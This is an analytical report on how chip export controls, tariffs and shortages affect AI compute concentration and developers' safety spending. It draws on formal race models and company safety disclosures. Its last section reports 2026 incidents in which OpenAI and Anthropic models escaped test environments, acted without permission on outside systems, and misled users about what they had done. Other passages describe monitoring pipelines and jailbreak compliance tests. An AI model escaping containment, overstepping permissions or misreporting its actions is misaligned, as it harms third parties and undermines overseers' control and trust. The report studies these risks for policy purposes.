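Controls encourage new suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their suppliers in other countries gained revenue. Another study, cited by CEPA, found that controls from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese technology firms to produce more high-quality innovations. With two separate chip industries, the leading seller would be less dominant, but the effect so far is small because Huawei makes less than 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

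Cloud companies are a stronger challenge to Nvidia. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own chips at a single campus in Indiana, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of Google's TPUs in 2026. A shortage of Nvidia chips gives other developers a reason to switch to Amazon's and Google's chips too. This would reduce concentration among chip sellers, but it would benefit Google and Amazon, which already own much of the world's compute.

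Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a company offer AI without paying to train a model. They are most attractive when the leading developers ration their services. Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Anthropic's Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. Some of those customers will move to OpenAI or Google, and others to open models such as DeepSeek's, where Epoch AI thinks demand may be surging. But many of the best open models are Chinese, so strict limits on China's compute may also weaken one of the main checks on the leading American developers.

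Some shocks hurt the leading developer most. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute, and one expects 200 more this year while the other expects 50. With normal deliveries, they end the year with 300 and 150 units, and the concentration index for the pair is about 5,560. If a blockade of Taiwan stops all deliveries, both stay at 100 and the index is 5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, so a halt in production would at first stop their share from rising, until they outbid other users for existing chips.

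### How much did trade shocks cause?

The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The chip tariff and the Gulf war came later, and the memory shortage had just begun, so none of them explains much of the rise.

Export controls could explain part of the eight-point rise in the five owners' share, since chips that Chinese companies could not buy went to others. If those chips would otherwise have come proportionally from every other owner's purchases, Chinese companies would have had to own about 2.25 million more of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to bring the share back to 63 percent. That is more than half of all the compute they now have, including rented and smuggled chips. They would have struggled to pay for so many, given that Alibaba's yearly AI budget is less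 than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. The controls may account for two or three of the eight points.

The main reason AI is concentrating in fewer companies is the cost of scale. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Only a company with huge revenue or very patient investors can do that, and the better models that result bring in more revenue for the next round of spending. The big cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year. American developers all faced the same export rules and almost no chip tariffs during this consolidation, so trade policy can't explain why some of them pulled ahead of others.

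Trade measures have had a larger effect on which countries have frontier developers. If a Chinese company had as much compute as Anthropic, the index for the leading developers would fall from 2,220 to about 1,820, a drop nearly three times as large as the increase from the Colossus 1 deal. That drop is an upper limit on what the controls could have prevented, because such a company would need about 30 percent of all the compute now available to China, and Chinese developers would have had less money than American ones even without the controls.

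Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, before hourly rents rose and specialist clouds began to struggle for money. The chip shortage has probably increased concentration since then, but AI demand caused most of the shortage. Of the trade measures adopted in 2026, the November rule seems the most likely to increase concentration, because it makes chips harder to get for the foreign clouds that compete with the largest American ones.

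## In theory, when does a chip shock lead developers to spend more on safety?

A chip shock can lead developers to do more safety work or less, and economists' models of technology races help to show which. Safety tends to improve if keeping stronger models safe takes a growing share of compute, or if the shock leaves one developer far ahead of the others. It tends to get worse if the shock leaves a determined rival only slightly behind.

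### Rivals, leads and information

In the simplest model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

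A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 40 percent chance of a safe result.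 A shock that doubled the lead would raise this chance to 80 percent, and one that erased the lead would reduce it to zero.

The number of teams also matters. The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
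| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

The table also shows risk rising as teams learn more, but later work disputes this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason why openness might help. If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, each knows that if it stops, the other will too, and the race ends at a definite point. If they notice only after a long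 delay, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other in this way. On this view, an export control can increase risk if it pushes a rival into smuggling chips and renting them in secret, because each side then knows less about the other.

### A race in which developers buy compute

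The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot buy capability, so a chip price has no place in the model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add one. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is the performance of the developer's AI, *B* is the developer's skill at turning compute into performance, and *β* is the percentage by which performance rises when the compute spent on it rises by 1 percent. *A* and *α* are the corresponding quantities for safety. The letter *s* now means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of no disaster.

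The most important symbol is *θ*, the percentage by which those odds fall when performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same. It measures the safety tax. If *θ* is 0, a stronger AI is no harder to make safe. If *θ* is negative, better performance and safety go together, as they might in self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were dangerous.

With two developers, the first one's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

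*q*₁ = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Each developer tries to make its own payoff as large as possible:

payoff = *σ* × *q* − (1 − *σ*) × *d* − *r* × (*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

Here *σ* is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, which is the product of each developer's own chance of safety, *s*/(1 + *s*). Winning is worth 1 only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses *d*, whoever caused it. The last term is the developer's spending on compute. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

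The model has no simple formula for its equilibrium, so a computer program starts from a guess, finds each developer's best reply to the other's choice, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many combinations of values, so the claims are reliable patterns rather than proofs.

A higher price makes developers buy less compute for both uses. Suppose they multiply both *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ by the same factor *c*, which is below 1. Performance changes by a factor of *c*^*β*, and this changes the odds of safety by *c*^(−*θβ*). The cut in safety compute changes the odds by *c*^*α*. Together, the odds change by a factor of

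*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

A number below 1 raised to a negative power is greater than 1. The odds of safety therefore improve if *θβ* is greater than *α*, or in other words if *θ* > *α*/*β*. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but its formal claim, derivation and chart all agree on this version.)

If a developer doubles its performance compute, it must multiply its safety compute by 2^(*θβ*/*α*) to stay equally safe. With *α* and *β* both 0.5, that means four times as much safety compute at *θ* = 2, but only 1.4 times as much at *θ* = 0.5. When *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*, the same condition as before, larger models need a growing share of compute for safety, so a shock that makes everyone build smaller models helps.

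For example, a developer with a fixed budget that bears all of a 25 percent tariff buys 20 percent fewer chips. Let *α* = *β* = 0.5 and each developer's initial odds of safety be 9 to 1.

- If *θ* = 2, the odds change by 0.8^(−0.5) = 1.118 and rise to 10.1 to 1. The chance of a safe outcome goes from 90 to about 91 percent.
- If *θ* = 0.5, the odds change by 0.8^0.25 = 0.946 and fall to 8.5 to 1. The chance of a safe outcome goes from 90 to about 89.5 percent.

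These figures apply to one developer, or to the whole race if only the winner can cause a disaster. If two developers each have their own risk of causing a disaster, the chance that neither does starts at 81 percent, then rises to 83 percent or falls to 80 percent.

In equilibrium the change is smaller still, because developers also adjust how they divide their compute. When the odds improve, extra safety compute is worth less, so they move some of it to performance, and they do the reverse when the odds get worse. In the two-developer game with independent risks and *d* = 0, a 25 percent price rise leaves each developer with about a 90.5 percent chance of safety at *θ* = 2 and 89.6 percent at *θ* = 0.5.

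A tariff of this size therefore barely affects safety in the model. A much larger shock, such as a year without deliveries, has more effect. It would leave the example lab from earlier sections with a third of its planned compute. If the lab kept the same split, its chance of safety would be 94 percent at *θ* = 2 and 87 percent at *θ* = 0.5.

### Tariffs, shortages and export controls in the model

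A tariff that every developer pays is a general price rise, so its effect depends on whether *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*. The January 2026 duty should have almost no effect, since American developers hardly pay it. A broad American tariff would raise costs for developers in the United States but not for Chinese developers, so it would also narrow the American lead.

A shortage that cuts every developer's compute by the same proportion has the same effect on safety as a price rise that cuts purchases by that much. If companies with long contracts receive their full orders and others do not, the shortage works more like an export control on the companies without long contracts.

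In the model, an export control raises the price for only one rival. If two developers start out identical, a small price rise for one has about half the effect of the same rise for both, and in the same direction, because each contributes equally to the total risk. So a mild control between such developers improves safety if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β* and worsens it otherwise.

A small discount on compute for one developer can make the outcome less safe, unless *θ* is low. But Jensen and colleagues find that as one developer's compute becomes almost free and its rival's price stays the same, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1.

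The formula for the chance of winning explains the difference. If a developer's chance of winning is *q*, a 1 percent rise in its own performance adds about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points to that chance. The gain is 0.25 points when the developers are level, 0.24 points when one has a 60 percent chance of winning, and 0.09 points at 90 percent. A small advantage therefore leaves nearly all of the pressure to race, and the favored developer uses some of its cheap compute to build a stronger and more dangerous system. Its rival, now less likely to win the prize, has less reason to protect the prize from a disaster. With a very large advantage, the leader gains almost nothing from more performance and has most of the prize to lose in a disaster, so it spends on safety.

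An export control so strict that the rival can buy almost no chips should ease the pressure on the leader in the same way, though it does not make the leader's chips cheaper. The table shows the direction of each effect.

| Shock | If safety needs a growing share of compute (*θ* > *α*/*β*) | If it needs a shrinking share (*θ* < *α*/*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff that all developers pay | Safer | Less safe |
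| Shortage that cuts everyone equally | Safer | Less safe |
| Mild export control on an equal rival | Slightly safer | Slightly less safe |
| Slightly cheaper chips for one of two equals | Slightly less safe | Slightly safer |
| Control that removes the rival from the race | Safer | Safer |

The bottom row depends on the assumption, which Jensen and colleagues point out, that the prize for winning is fixed. If developers also gain from having a better AI sooner, a leader without rivals still has a reason to hurry. Real developers do gain from this, because customers pay more for stronger models.

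Tariff exemptions and other subsidies mean that developers pay different prices. Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one developer is twice as productive as its rival and a subsidy halves the price for whoever gets it. With independent risks, the safest policy at high *θ* was to subsidise nobody. At moderately high *θ*, it was to subsidise only the more productive developer, because a larger lead reduced the pressure on it. At low *θ*, subsidising the weaker developer was safer than subsidising the stronger one, because a wider gap forced the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

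The model supports only in some cases the common argument for export controls that the restricted rival is less careful. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, cheap compute should go to the one that thinks safety is hard. Favoring the more careful developer can backfire when their views differ only a little, or when being careful means fearing a disaster more. In the second case, the less fearful developer cuts more corners when disadvantaged than the careful one does, so it is often safer to help the less fearful one.

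### Leaders and laggards

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a close race is the most dangerous if teams know each other's capabilities. In its model, the leader always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can also be safer. It models two countries that learn more about a technology over time and decide when to use it, and either country can cause a disaster.

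If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country has little chance, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging country is fairly close, it risks using an unsafe version because waiting means losing. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk. On this theory, the worst export control leaves a hostile rival behind but still capable. A control that leaves the rival hopelessly behind is safer, and having no control may be safer too.

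An experiment supports the idea that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it exposed the participant to a risk that could build up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. The experiment leaves out one reason developers might be careless, because each participant bore the risk of their own choices, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt people who took no part in the race.

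Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase risk. If a government learns how to make its most powerful system a little safer, it may use that system instead of a weaker one. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce risk. Likewise, if a chip shock leads developers to do more safety research, they may use some of the benefit to release stronger models sooner.

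A clear lead can also make a bargain possible. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return for access to the leader's other discoveries. Whether both sides would keep the deal depends on the gap between them, which a chip control changes.

### Newer models, with time and growing compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on research. Safety knowledge accumulates each month, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches a given level of capability. The paper's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. With three labs, racing takes 18 months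 and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent.

A racing lab slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is now the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. For three labs the result is 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule, and most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

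Gan's equations imply what a chip shock would do, though Gan does not study one. Progress depends on total compute multiplied by the share used for research, and the formula for the hurdle does not include compute. If every lab had 20 percent less compute throughout, each would raise its research share from 50 to 62.5 percent and finish on the same date. The whole cut would come out of the compute that serves customers. The race would slow only if the cut exceeded about 47 percent, because research can take at most 95 percent of compute.

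Real labs could not do this for long, because they need revenue from customers, which the labs in Gan's model do not take into account. But the example shows how a moderate shortage might leave the race as fast and as dangerous as before. A shock that drove out one of the three labs would have a larger effect. In the model, research would fall to 11 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 53 percent. The concentration that chip shortages cause could therefore improve safety, despite its drawbacks.

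Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without an agreement. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed, while safety advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Under a constant disaster rate, both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if that rate is at least

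(*v* − *g*) × *m*

where *v* is the maximum speed of development, *g* is the speed of safety progress and *m* is how fast both firms' profits grow as they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh set *v* to 1. If *g* is 0.4 and a chip shortage cuts *v* to 0.8, the necessary disaster rate falls by a third, from 0.6*m* to 0.4*m*. If the shortage slows safety research by a fifth as well, it falls by a fifth. A shock that slows both firms therefore makes restraint more attractive, but over a middle range of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the firms could still end up racing.

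In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races. The leader advances its capabilities to a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This fits the hope that a lead gives a developer time for safety work, though the lead shrinks during the pause. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before the other responds.

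*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries. Restricting the follower's research lengthens the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader, while some rules that slow only the leader raise the global risk. A tariff that slowed only American developers could also raise that risk.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, disagree most clearly with the idea that scarce compute is good for safety. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once there are enough firms. Below that threshold, a firm expects to gain from building advanced AI. Above it, firms expect to lose by building it but race anyway, because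 a rival's disaster would hurt them too. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to work on both safety and capability. A chip shortage would then make a small group of developers less safe, but it could make a large group safer.

Whether a chip shock raises safety spending therefore depends on *θ* in one model and on the number of firms in another. The two results may be compatible, since each model leaves out things the other includes, but a single model is not enough to establish the sign of the effect.

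### Doubts about the models

The largest gap in the compute-pricing model is the value of *θ*, for which Jensen and colleagues try a range of values rather than making an estimate. They cite early Anthropic research, in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, as an example of safety keeping up with performance. That would suggest that *θ* is low, and so that shortages are bad for safety. But the models were small by today's standards, and avoiding harmful answers in conversation is not the same as avoiding a catastrophe.

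There are reasons to expect a higher *θ* for the most capable systems. Testers have more abilities to check in a stronger model, and its failures can do more damage. Gan's scenario places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the climb to expert-level AI, but this is also an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, but does not measure how much harder safety becomes as models improve. Researchers could estimate *θ* by recording how much compute developers need to bring successive models to the same standard of safety. They would also need estimates of *α* and *β*. Even then, *θ* might differ between making a chatbot polite and keeping control of an AI that does research.

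The compute-pricing model also leaves out time and assumes a fixed number of developers. Real developers already own chips, so a price rise at first affects only their new purchases. They can also leave the race or join it later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, which is more likely when their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long to learn from other firms' experiments. A chip shock that delayed smaller firms could make this excessive waiting worse, but it would leave fewer firms rushing to be first.

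Safety research also needs researchers, time and access to models, not just compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of normal progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half rises with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If a shortage led a lab to halve that share, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, safety knowledge would grow only about 15 percent more slowly. Progress in this model depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so a cut in total compute that left the share unchanged would not slow safety learning. Capability research would slow unless the lab moved chips to it from serving customers, so safety could catch up. If safety research instead depends on the number of experiments, as capability research does, much of this advantage disappears.

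A developer short of chips but not of money could also hire more safety researchers. Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out this response because its developers can buy only compute. The response matters most in a shortage or under an export control, when a developer may have money that it cannot spend on chips, whereas a tariff also leaves the developer with less money.

These race models all assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead models companies that build products on one provider's AI and compete partly on safety. This competition pushes them to invest more in safety, but it also lowers their profits and so their ability to pay for it, and investment does not simply rise with the number of rivals. A chip tariff would reduce profits without giving customers any new reason to demand safety, so in such a market it would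 probably reduce safety investment. We can infer little from this about precautions against a catastrophe, which customers mostly cannot see.

A shortage also changes where developers get compute for safety. In Gan's allocation model, customers lose little at first when compute is taken from them, and the dates of new models don't change. If more of the safety work is done early, giving up 11.5 percent of customer services cuts the model's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But customers lose more with each further cut, and past some point it does less harm to take the compute from capability research, which also slows development. A developer whose customers are already short of compute is closer to that point, so in theory a shortage strengthens the case for freeing compute for safety by building stronger models more slowly. But a lab racing its rivals has an incentive not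 to slow down.

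## What do developers do with safety work when chips are scarce?

OpenAI has treated safety work in opposite ways while chips were scarce. In 2023 and 2024 it reportedly withheld much of the compute it had promised its main safety team. In 2026 it spent heavily on safeguards and put safety work first in the queue. The shortage can't explain the difference, because chips were hard to get in both periods.

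### What a cut does to the safety budget

A developer that loses compute tends to put its customers and its main training run first, so it makes most of its cuts to experiments and safety work. Safety work includes testing new models, monitoring their behaviour and studying how to control them.

The table shows a hypothetical lab that has 100 units of compute and loses 10, but doesn't cut the compute for its customers or training run. The lab gives safety 5 units, the share in Gan's allocation model, and its research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses for experiments.

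| Use of compute | Before the cut | Safety and experiments share the cut | Safety protected | Safety dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Main training run | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Experiments | 40 | 31.1 | 30 | 35 |
| Safety work | 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Research speed | 100% | 88% | 87% | 94% |

Safety work is easy to cut because it brings in no direct revenue and much of the damage from neglecting it falls on other people. But fully protecting it from the cut slows this lab's research by only about one percentage point more than sharing the cut would. Dropping safety work gains six points, which might tempt a lab in a close race.

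Some safety work is easier to cut than the rest. Monitoring uses a roughly fixed proportion of the compute it covers, so it shrinks along with the experiments. Testing a new model takes about the same amount of compute however many chips the lab has, so it uses a larger share of the total after a cut. Long-term research has no deadline, so it is the easiest to postpone.

### What companies have disclosed

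In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include compute secured later. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 stock would be about 2 percent of the total after two years and less than 1 percent after three.

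The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and press reports described OpenAI repeatedly turning down its requests for chips. This is the closest to a documented case of safety research losing out in a shortage. However, Leike mainly blamed the company's priorities, and a lab with those priorities might have refused the requests even without a shortage.

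Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testers must now match the effort they expect from potential attackers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If half of the invented lab's 40 units of experiments needed this monitoring, it would take 4 units, nearly the whole safety budget.

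OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models. For the stronger Astra models, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. Safety's share of compute therefore rose with capability. The compute-pricing model predicts that a shortage improves safety under this condition (a high *θ*).

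Better engineering can bring that share down again. In early 2025, Anthropic's first filters against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. A year later the company reported a version that added about 1 percent. Scarce chips give developers a reason to look for such savings, although Anthropic would have wanted them anyway.

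### Time for testing

By April 2025, OpenAI had reportedly greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Financial Times reported that some testers had days instead of the months they once had. Competition was the usual explanation, and nobody blamed a lack of chips.

Rushing also makes tests worse. Anthropic's safety policy used to require a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company changed this to six months because the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A review of the policy's first year, on Anthropic's policy page, found that some tests had left out basic methods for eliciting a model's capabilities.

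Companies seldom publish how many days their testers had, so any comparison with 2026 is indirect. Anthropic's current policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, but the company publishes those reports every three to six months and doesn't tie them to each model release. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal testing came only days or weeks before a planned launch, but the results still led the company to stop the release.

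### Rules that depend on rivals

Some safety policies let a company weaken its precautions if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, which is how much danger one more model adds. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm.

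The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with "High or Critical capability" in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so this wording may change.

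Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is looser. In deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, the framework treats the risk added by Google's release as probably low. It also accepts security for a model's weights that matches what others use for similar models. The clause doesn't require Google to disclose that it relied on a rival's behaviour.

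Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. Under the current version, from July, stricter behaviour depends on rivals' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match them. Its board and an independent trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to that from other developers' models.

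No company seems to have publicly invoked a clause of this kind. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause requires the company to disclose any use of it, but Google could rely on its clause without outsiders noticing.

Developers can also bend their rules without such a clause, as xAI did while it had plenty of chips. It released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on a test of dishonesty, well over the company's own limit, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

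A chip shock affects these clauses by changing what rivals can build. A developer with few chips can trigger OpenAI's clause only if its model reaches the High threshold, so an export control that delays the model from reaching it also delays any loosening of OpenAI's safety requirements. Export controls are less likely to trigger Anthropic's promise to slow down when it leads, because its American rivals also count as competitors.

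Small adjustments could also add up. If five developers each loosened their safeguards enough to raise overall risk by 10 percent, and each considered its own change minor, overall risk would rise by 61 percent.

### Developers with little compute

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, and outside tests in 2025 found their models easier to misuse. In January, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests, reworded by an automated jailbreak method, on DeepSeek's R1, and the model complied with all of them. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it is not neutral, but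 Cisco's result is consistent with its finding.

Lack of compute does not explain these failures well. Cisco's test cost less than $50, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek spent on training. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, yet its Llama 3.1 complied with 96 percent of the same requests. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent.

Open release explains part of the gap. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper and eight months after the model's release. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with an older OpenAI model, and much safer with the company's filters on.

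Chinese law requires companies to assess a public chatbot before launch, and a 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with political content. A developer can therefore spend a lot on this testing and do little about cyberattacks or loss of control.

Law also shapes American companies' behaviour. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It adds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

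Company culture is harder to measure, but xAI and DeepSeek show that both rich and poor developers can be lax. Compute probably matters more for precautions that use a lot of it. A 20 percent monitoring overhead would be a heavy burden for a startup that rents a few thousand chips, and a thorough search for dangerous abilities in a frontier model takes many long runs. The 2025 tests provide almost no evidence about such precautions.

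### What carelessness cost in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and acted without permission on other organisations' systems. The safety work that followed took up time at both companies.

On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Secure computing capacity was scarce for a few weeks, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

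The company was also under commercial pressure when it paused. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that its revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, which disappointed some investors, and that its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu also quotes online sceptics who suspected that a safety pause could hide a disappointing training run, a suspicion that outsiders would find hard to disprove.

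Anthropic at first seemed to take a different course, arguing in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, a pause that Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) compares with OpenAI's.

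OpenAI paused training again after another escape on September 20 (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to "meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was more capable than earlier ones but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Customers dislike both habits, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withhold the model, so the decision is weaker evidence of concern for other people's safety than it may seem.

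Parrack estimates that failed runs, pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A 25 percent cut in a year's chip deliveries set back the example lab in an earlier section by nearly six weeks. Two weeks of OpenAI's research compute is worth about $1 billion, if half of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 went to research. The pause itself cost less, because it covered only some of the work and other jobs could use the chips.

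Monitoring may therefore save as much compute as it uses. In the invented lab, 4 units of monitoring use as much compute in a year as five weeks of experiments, so the lab breaks even if monitoring prevents five weeks of lost experiments a year. A chip shortage hardly changes this, because it makes the monitoring and the lost weeks more expensive by the same proportion. A lab that expects such stoppages has a selfish reason to keep monitoring its models when chips are scarce, but not to keep up research that is only useful years later.

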